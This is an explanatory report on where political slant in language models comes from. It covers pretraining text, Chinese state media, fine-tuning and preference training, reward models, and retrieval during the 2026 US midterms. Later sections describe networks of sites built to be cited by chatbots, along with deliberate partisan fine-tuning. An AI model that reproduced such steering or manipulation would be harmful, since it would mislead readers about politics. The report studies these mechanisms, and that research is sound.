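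The ratios are approximate because the classifier made errors. On news articles that people had labeled individually, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and it labeled most of the ones it missed neutral. This suggests that the true ratios are higher. But other errors could have inflated the left-leaning count. About 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral, so if the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of those as political, the mislabeled documents would make up about a sixth of all the documents it labeled left or right. The classifier's instructions also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as its right-leaning counterpart, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name in the United States.

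As a check, the researchers counted documents from the websites of 94 popular American news outlets. In the three collections that record web addresses, 80–86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. This adds only modest support, because the researchers had labeled 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning.

Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini labeled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, and the researchers calculated

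> stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the Pile, for example, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, a stance of +0.37. On migration, 459 supported restrictions and 533 opposed them, a stance of −0.07. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, repeating each in many wordings. The models' stances correlated with those of the text at 0.88 on average.

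This average covers seven pairings of a model with a body of text, and each correlation uses only eight points, one per issue. Five of the pairings involve versions of OLMo 3. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. The four pretraining collections are also so alike in their stances (average correlation 0.96) that Falcon's answers would match the Pile nearly as well as they match Falcon's own training text. The study is good evidence that the political part of these collections leans left and that the models' opinions do too. It cannot show that one causes the other, and it tested the models with a questionnaire rather than by having them write news.

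### Training models on partisan text

To show that training text causes a slant, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining separate copies of the models on left-leaning, center and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit, then gave each copy the Political Compass Test.

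Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the test's social axis, which runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Most shifts were much smaller. News text changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 on average and its economic score by 0.90, and training on more partisan text for longer did not push the model to either extreme. Shifts this small may not come from the text's slant, since Kamal and colleagues found that neutral text can move these scores about as much.

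The same researchers also trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, which tests for slant without relying on the questionnaire. Copies trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at recognizing hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better when the targets were white people or men. For most groups, the best and worst copies differed by only two or three points out of 100. Copies trained on one side's text were also stricter about misinformation from the other side's outlets. A newsroom that used such a model to check claims could apply different standards to the two parties.

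### From state media to chatbot answers

The most complete account of how slanted text gets into a model's answers concerns the Chinese government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies.

The first study looked for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. The researchers compared its pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, shared many five-word sequences with these articles. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching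 pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized any state-coordinated phrases. The researchers gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore very probably learned from state-coordinated text, but the memorized phrases do not show that this text changed their answers to other questions.

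The third study is the only one of the six that shows training text changing a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics, and other Chinese web pages. All versions then received the same post-training in English and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a version trained on no extra Chinese text. It rated the answers of the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles as more favorable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripted news had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

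The researchers illustrate the change with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The answer was yes from both the version without extra Chinese text and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles generated "China is a democratic country". The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favorable, not by how much. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because text used late in training tends to have more influence, and Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles after all its other pretraining text.

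If commercial models have learned from state media, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, with each pair translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese version 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The gap was wider for larger models. With language models as judges, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and Chinese question-and-answer sites. These two studies show that the language of a question changes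 the answer, but they don't show why, since Chinese text could be more favorable to China for reasons other than state scripts.

The sixth study is purely correlational. It compared models' answers about the politics of 37 countries in each country's main language and in English. Each country was home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favored its government compared with the answers in English. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little, or those in English were slightly more favorable. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it did not arise simply because some languages produce more positive answers. The countries also differ in other ways, such as how much text exists in their languages, and the study cannot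 rule out every such explanation.

The models in the published figures date from 2023 to early 2025. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern. They have no evidence that governments set out to influence the models. A newsroom working in Vietnamese or Turkmen could therefore get a more pro-government draft than one making the same request of the same model in English, even if an American company made the model.

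### Why some base models look neutral

If pretraining text creates a slant, base models should already show it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found little sign of geopolitical slant in base models. They gave seven base models and their post-trained versions short scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They classed six of the seven base models as near neutral when prompted in English. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1.

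These results show that post-training can create a strong slant, but they don't rule out the pretraining text as another source. The range that the researchers called near neutral included odds of about two to one against China. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss some of a base model's tendencies. When they asked the questions in Chinese, all seven base models shifted toward China, most of them slightly, as Waight and colleagues' account would predict. But the Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could have caused some of the shift.

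Both sets of findings make sense if pretraining supplies the associations and post-training, often guided by a reward model, changes which of them appear in the answers.

### Languages, regions and groups with little text

In a language with little text, one prolific source can dominate. 100,000 scripted articles would make up 0.1% of a collection with 100 million pages in their language, but 10% of one with a million. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases, and use a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere. The imbalance grows because state outlets often publish for free, while many independent ones charge readers or, like *The New York Times*, have gone to court to stop AI companies from using their work.

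A slant can also spread between languages. The scripted articles in the Llama 2 experiment were in the simplified characters of mainland China, but they made answers more favorable to the Chinese government in other languages too. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, followed by Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A news service in Taiwan could therefore get slanted text from a model trained on articles that its own journalists would never have published.

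Models also differ in the mix of languages they learn from. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* suggests that a model built for just Russian and English, such as YandexGPT, may lean further toward the outlook of Russian writing than one that covers many languages, because Russian makes up a larger share of its training text. Similarly, if most of the available English text about a country comes from foreign reporters who visit during wars and elections, a model will tend to describe the country through those events and in those reporters' terms.

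News favors unusual events, so a model that learns from it can associate a group with something few of its members did. Suppose the Eastmere shelter has 80 residents, one is convicted of shoplifting, and 30 of the next 100 articles about the residents mention it. The model learns how often writers mention the crime (30%), not the share of residents who committed it (about 1%). Articles by or about the other 79 would weaken the association, but people with little access to publishing write few of them.

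Developers can make the shortage worse when they clean their training text. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that filters for offensive language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, and that filters designed around English can change the mix of topics. If a filter removes much of what a group writes about itself, more of the remaining text about that group comes from other people. Deleting duplicate pages also changes how often a fact appears in the training text. The effect of a filter on bias is hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on all of a collection with models trained on only the tenth that a quality filter ranked highest. Filtering raised one stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points in another.

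## How post-training changes the slant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with preference training on judgments of which answers are better. Both stages use far less text than pretraining, but they can change a model's stance on a political issue within a few hundred training steps. Researchers agree that post-training can create a slant but disagree about how much of the slant in existing models comes from it.

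### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with answers written by people or other models. It uses the same penalty as pretraining, but only for the words of the answer, and adjusts the model to make those words more probable. The model picks up how the answers are written as well as their content. If the sample news stories usually open with the government's position, the model's own stories will tend to do so too.

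In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two public sets of examples, stopping at intervals to ask the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. One set, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the model had reached about that level after 9% of the training. The other set, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers. Training on it barely changed the same model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Neither set had a political purpose. A developer who trains a model on another company's chatbot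 conversations may therefore unintentionally copy that chatbot's caution, and perhaps its default to the center.

### Learning from preferences

Preference training in its classic form has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns to score answers so that the ones raters picked get higher scores.
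3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a program makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty stops the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the rated pairs themselves.

In step 2, a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns two reward scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

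> probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If a reward model gives two stories equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50%. That chance rises to 55% if the first story scores 0.2 higher, 73% if it scores 1 higher and 88% if it scores 2 higher. Suppose raters compare pairs of news stories that differ only in using "asylum seekers" or "illegal migrants", and choose the "asylum seekers" version 55 times out of 100. The reward model will learn to score that version about 0.2 higher.

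Step 3 can turn this slight preference into a near-rule. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this training approximates:

> new probability = old probability × e^(strength × reward), rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 1

"Strength" expresses how much the training values reward compared with staying close to the original model. If the model used "asylum seekers" 70% of the time before preference training, a steady reward difference of 0.2 has these effects:

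| Strength | "Asylum seekers" | "Illegal migrants" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | 86% | 14% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

The raters were split 55 to 45, but at a strength of 10 the model uses the majority's preferred term 19 times out of 20. The same would happen in the other direction if raters slightly preferred "illegal migrants". Small differences also add up within a story, because reward models score whole answers. If ten word choices that lean the same way each add 0.2 to the score, a story with all ten scores 2 points more than a story with none.

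These numbers are based on the assumption that the raters' preference is consistent. In the public preference data that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same political stance, so training had little political difference to amplify. Preference training on that data after fine-tuning usually changed the probability of a stance by less than 0.15. They call the effect minimal, but that seems to understate it for climate change, where one training method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27. When they built pairs of answers that took different stances, preference training could reshape the model's positions.

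### Reward models that favored left-leaning statements

The best-known evidence that reward models have a political lean comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and developers have long since replaced them.

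Those preferences mixed many goals, such as politeness and helpfulness. To isolate accuracy, the researchers trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and four datasets: claims checked against Wikipedia, school-level science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple true and false statements written by models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

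Fulay and colleagues tested whether the lean came from political content in the facts or from the style of the statements. They found political content in about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. Style could explain the lean if, for example, false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, because a reward model might then penalize the word wherever it appeared. A very simple program that used only runs of up to three words reproduced the lean for the model-written facts, but not for the other three collections. The researchers did not identify the cause.

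The results by topic make it hard to argue that the reward models leaned left simply because they had learned that the left is right about the facts. Both groups of models scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation, and those trained on facts also did so on the death penalty. The fact-trained models leaned left most strongly on labor unions, a subject that a collection of science questions doesn't cover.

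The lean more likely came from the base model. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and all 12 of the fact-trained ones started as Pythia. Ceron and colleagues counted more than twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in Pythia's training text. Christian and colleagues later showed that reward models inherit preferences in this way. They asked ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", more than those built on Meta's Llama, which favored words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The base models already differed in this way, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical preferences.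 Neither "love" nor "freedom" is partisan, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it produced the political lean.

The link with size has some later support. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice questionnaire, though this result has the usual weaknesses of questionnaires.

### Does the slant arise before or during post-training?

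The case for post-training rests on comparisons of base models with their tuned versions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that a model's answers were distributed exactly like a group's. These are the scores for one of OpenAI's base models and for a later model tuned with human feedback:

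| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

The base model matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well. The tuned model matched the liberals better than the conservatives, but it matched both less well than the base model did. One reason is that tuned models tended to put nearly all the probability on a single answer. If a group splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that also splits 60–40 scores 1, while a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of Americans. The lean also varied by subject, with the same model expressing conservative views on religion.

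Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found most of them left of center, while five base models were not. Bladon and Bent found base models to be near neutral, and Trhlik and Stenetorp's results for base models are consistent with this pattern.

Ceron and colleagues found the lean before post-training began. The base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the finished model on eight policy issues, though less strongly, and on two of them its lean was not statistically significant. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied errors of reasoning instead of politics. The researchers swapped the fine-tuning data of two model families and found that the models' biases still resembled those of models with the same pretraining more than those of models with the same fine-tuning.

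These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a base model takes the left-leaning side of 55% of propositions and its tuned version 85%. A single run of a 62-question test can't reliably distinguish 55% from an even split, so a researcher would report that the base model was neutral and that post-training created the slant. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers per statement by asking each of 72 wordings 30 times, which is enough to detect a small but consistent tendency.

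Base models are also bad at answering test questions. Rozado noted that the base models he tested often failed to answer coherently, and in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an earlier OLMo base model answered "no" all 1,222 times. The near-neutral scores of base models may therefore be weak evidence that they are politically neutral.

Tuned models respond more than base models to hints about what the asker wants. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions. In four of the five pairs, a misleading cue in the prompt changed the base model's answers at most 4% as often as the tuned model's. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the tuned models with the strongest left lean also moved furthest to the right when the asker was a conservative Republican.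 Part of the difference in slant between base and tuned models may therefore come from tuned models adapting to an asker who seems to be an academic, which base models don't do.

In the fifth pair, the base model, Qwen 2.5, followed cues far more often than the other four base models. Its developer, Alibaba, had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so post-training had already influenced this "base" model indirectly. Post-training also affects some models more than others. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning*, post-training raised the average bias score of a small Llama model from 12.8 to 28.7, with wide margins of error, but hardly changed that of a larger one (9.2 to 9.4).

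Finally, the studies used different baselines. Santurkar and colleagues asked which Americans a model's answers resemble, while Ceron and colleagues asked whether the answers support a policy more often than they oppose it. If most conservatives and most liberals favor a certain environmental rule, a model whose answers also favor it would count as taking a stance under Ceron's measure but not as leaning toward either side under Santurkar's.

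On balance, the evidence suggests that pretraining often gives models a weak lean, which post-training usually strengthens and makes more consistent. The evidence for news text is limited because base models wrote news in only one of these studies, Trhlik and Stenetorp's.

### Developers' choices

Post-training is also the stage at which a developer can most easily choose a slant. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) pushed the same two open models to the left or to the right by adjusting only a small fraction of their parameters. They collected posts from Truth Social or from Democratic forums on Reddit, then used a larger model to turn them into requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. One question in the right-leaning set is how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected answer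 names *The New York Times* and the BBC. A model trained on such pairs could show informational bias as well as partisan wording, because it learns which sources to cite.

Companies state political aims for their models too. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) quotes an announcement in which Meta said that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it wanted Llama to present both sides of disputes. Elon Musk's xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that companies may move their models to the right to please the Trump administration.

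A study of the Swedish election in September 2026 shows how much current models differ. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) combined 107 issues, mostly from Swedish voting-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks, including a news article, an essay and a press release. They wrote three versions of each request in Swedish (neutral, in favor of the proposal and against it) and sent them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model behind ChatGPT. The models produced 146,350 usable texts from 148,302 attempts in July and August 2026, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each from +2 (only arguments in favor) to −2 (only arguments against).

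Under the neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar positions to one another. Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Children can receive prison sentences | +1.40 | +0.63 |
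| Sweden introduces a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Sweden repeals its Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, though Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The university summarized the result in the title of its press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

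That title claims more than the study can support. On average, the other five models wrote in favor of both a third legal gender and repealing the existing gender law, although the two proposals go in opposite directions. They seem to have argued for whatever the request named. The researchers' own example of a neutral request, an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", invites a supporting essay, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded issue. The distances to the parties don't settle the matter, because the parties' positions are all 1 or 2 points from zero. A model that scored zero on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party on average, and all the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92. Here too, a model can look centrist because its one-sided texts cancel out. Bruinsma and colleagues plan to have two people check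 a sample of Gemini's ratings but had not finished this when they published, and they have not yet reported the news articles separately from the other tasks.

Grok's difference from the other models is more convincing because every model received the same requests. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects it to Musk's stated wish that Grok should agree more with his politics: "we can also see more of those values in texts generated by Grok". Her explanation is plausible, and *PoliTune* shows that training a model to favour particular politics is technically easy, but Johansson's study did not examine how xAI trained Grok. Different pretraining text could also have caused the difference.

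In another test, the same company's models gave quite different results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, *The Washington Post* found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Even Grok leaned left more often than not, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro usually presented both sides. The two tests used different questions and partly different model versions. The political center also differs between countries, so a text favoring generous public health care can be near the center in Sweden and well to the left in the United States.

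### When accuracy favors one side

Some of the lean that researchers measure may come from models getting the facts right, which Hagendorff argues is not a fault. Developers train models to be honest, so a model should say that human activity is warming the climate and that vaccines work. People who deny these things are more often on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the right more often. It could look neutral only by treating false claims as reasonable alternatives, which is false balance. On this view, a measure that counts accuracy as slant is flawed, and "correcting" the slant would make the model less truthful.

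Hagendorff extends the argument to values. Developers also train models to avoid harm and treat groups fairly, and he considers these aims closer to left-wing than right-wing principles. He acknowledges that conservatives may give more weight to loyalty, authority and tradition, and that developers' guidelines leave these values out. This part of his case is weaker because a critic can accept all this and argue that the omission is the bias.

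The critics' best argument is that a model can have its facts right and still take sides on questions that facts can't settle. Evidence can show that the climate is warming, but it cannot determine who should pay for cutting emissions or how much unemployment is acceptable along the way. A model that takes a position on those questions can't justify it as accuracy. The results of Fulay and colleagues fit this objection, since training on facts produced a slant on labor unions and the death penalty, where people disagree mainly about values. Stanford Graduate School of Business also reports a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning, and more of them trusted the answers after a small change to the prompt made the answers more neutral. Users' perceptions can't show which answers were accurate, but a news organization has reason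 to care about them.

Each side is right about some sentences. In the Eastmere story, the police records support the mayor's side of the argument about thefts, and a model that reports them is not biased, even if an ideology classifier then scores the story further left. Leaving out the shelter's annual cost would also move the story left, but that would be bias, even though every remaining sentence would be true. A left–right score cannot distinguish the two cases. A better test is whether the model corrects errors from both sides equally readily. If it corrects the petition organizer's claim that thefts have risen, it should also correct a supporter who says that the shelter costs the town nothing.

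## How sources, their order and the prompt tilt a story

A model with no political lean can still write a slanted story. When it writes from retrieved pages, the story depends on how the request is worded, which pages the search engine found, how the system ordered them and what those pages left out. Outsiders can influence some of these factors without access to the model, and several did during the 2026 American midterm campaign.

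### From request to citation

A chatbot or newsroom tool that writes from the web typically works in six steps:

1. The system turns the request into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine selects pages that match, and the system discards any that it cannot open.
3. The system puts the remaining pages, or excerpts from them, into the prompt in some order, often with the best match first.
4. The model gives some pages more weight than others.
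5. The model writes the answer and may add details that none of the pages contain.
6. The model cites some of the pages, usually as links.

Suppose 40 web pages discuss the vote on the Eastmere shelter, half for the shelter and half against it. A reader asks a chatbot, "Why did the council ignore residents over the migrant shelter?"

| Stage | Pages for the shelter | Pages against |
|---|---|---|
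| On the web | 20 | 20 |
| Ten closest matches to the reader's wording | 4 | 6 |
| After losing two pages to a paywall | 2 | 6 |
| Top five, which go into the prompt | 1 | 4 |
| Cited in the answer | 0 | 2 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but the tilt they show can arise without any political preference. Even if the model treats all five pages alike, four-fifths of its material opposes the shelter. A reader who follows the two links will find that they support the answer.

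### Loaded questions and users' politics

The reader's question contains the claim that the council ignored residents. The claim affects the search, because pages by opponents of the shelter are more likely to use those words. It also affects the writing, because the easiest way to answer a "why" question is to accept the claim in it.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested how a question's wording affects citations when the search results stay the same. They collected 1,340 pairs of short news passages from 2024, each with one passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event. GPT-4o wrote neutral questions from both passages together, and loaded questions from only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning passage. Five models received a question and both passages, labeled with the outlets' names, and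 were told to answer by citing only the more relevant passage. The researchers ran each pair in both orders.

The researchers report the difference between left and right citations as a percentage of all citations. Converted into the share of citations that went to the left-leaning passage, their results are:

| Model | Left-worded question | Neutral question | Right-worded question |
|---|---|---|---|
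| GPT-4o | 62% | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 53% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 57% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 64% | 55% | 39% |

Changing the question from left-leaning to right-leaning wording moved the share by 15 to 25 percentage points. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a question written from one passage naturally fits that passage better. But the user still gets evidence from the side whose language they used, and a live search would probably add to the effect by returning more pages from that side.

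A request can tilt a story without being openly loaded. In the Swedish test by Bruinsma and colleagues, models tended to produce arguments for whatever proposal appeared in a supposedly neutral request.

A user's stated politics can have a similar effect, as Törnberg and Schimmel found when they described the user as a conservative Republican. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the MIT team also found chatbots "sensitive to steering". Törnberg and Schimmel used survey questions, so it is less certain how far a stated identity shifts a full news story. The risk is greatest for a service that adds information about the reader to every prompt, because two readers could then get different accounts of the same council meeting even if neither asked for a partisan one.

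### Which pages the search finds

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether seven chatbots cited partisan sites that imitate local newspapers when answering election questions. It published the results in *Politico* on September 25, 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the text named.

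One of these sites, *The Alaska Independent*, belongs to American Independent Media. Another, *The Alaska Navigator*, belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A reader could easily confuse *The Alaska Independent* with the *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local news outlet that reported who was behind both sites. A chatbot that names only the publication leaves out who owns it, which is what a reader most needs to know to judge it.

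ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok did so in 29.2%. The other five chatbots fell in between. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, these percentages represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A system that ignored politics when choosing pages would also have cited them more, so the gap alone is not further evidence of left-wing bias in the models.

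NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it profits from concern about chatbots' sources, and *Politico* did not repeat its audit. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. The analysts counted citations, which do not show whether an answer took the site's side.

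In one case from NPR's test the following month, the answer did favor the candidate the cited site promoted. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) recounts that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. That site presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

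The *Beacon* was one of 37 related sites that were all set up on September 15 and mostly promoted Democrats. Their operator, whom NPR could not identify, had designed them for chatbots. The sites explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and many articles were written as questions and answers. Each site also had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models.

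NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers, about five weeks after the sites first appeared. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question only once, and answers can vary between attempts. When NPR later repeated one question five times, ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time but did not always describe McCann's plan as the most detailed.

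Gemini's better result may have more to do with Google's search engine than with the model. In early October, at least one of the sites appeared on Google's first page of results, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it, and the sites were not on the first page when NPR searched later. Gemini uses Google's index, Claude uses Brave's, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google, according to *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute. The same model could therefore write different stories if it were connected to different search engines.

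A third test suggests how quickly a new source can spread. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude and an army* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* investigation of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the *Post*'s second round of tests.

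A site can gain from the selection step without being designed for chatbots. Free state media have an advantage in retrieval, as well as in training data, because other publishers use paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers. A commentary in CyberScoop reports FDD's finding that chatbots cited Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar funds, in response to 70% of neutral questions about the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza. This finding shows how heavily chatbots depend on one outlet, but it does not show that their answers were slanted. Al Jazeera also covers the war far more closely than most outlets do.

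AI answers can also leave out official sources. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six American states. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia was the main source for questions about candidates.

All these figures are most fairly compared with what the same person would have found by searching. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with questions built on foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots failed less often than the search engines and that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. However, a search page shows several results side by side, while a chatbot combines them into one account,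 so a reader may never see a page that contradicts it.

### The first page counts for more

The order of the source articles affects the generated text even when the articles themselves stay the same. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 120 American news articles about abortion and grouped them into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one that was neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a "concise, factual, and neutral overview" of each set once for each of the six possible orders, for a total of 240.

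Ma compared each overview with its three source articles using three metrics. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, so a paraphrase can still score high. ROUGE-L measures how much the texts share the same words in the same order, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the overview's statements.

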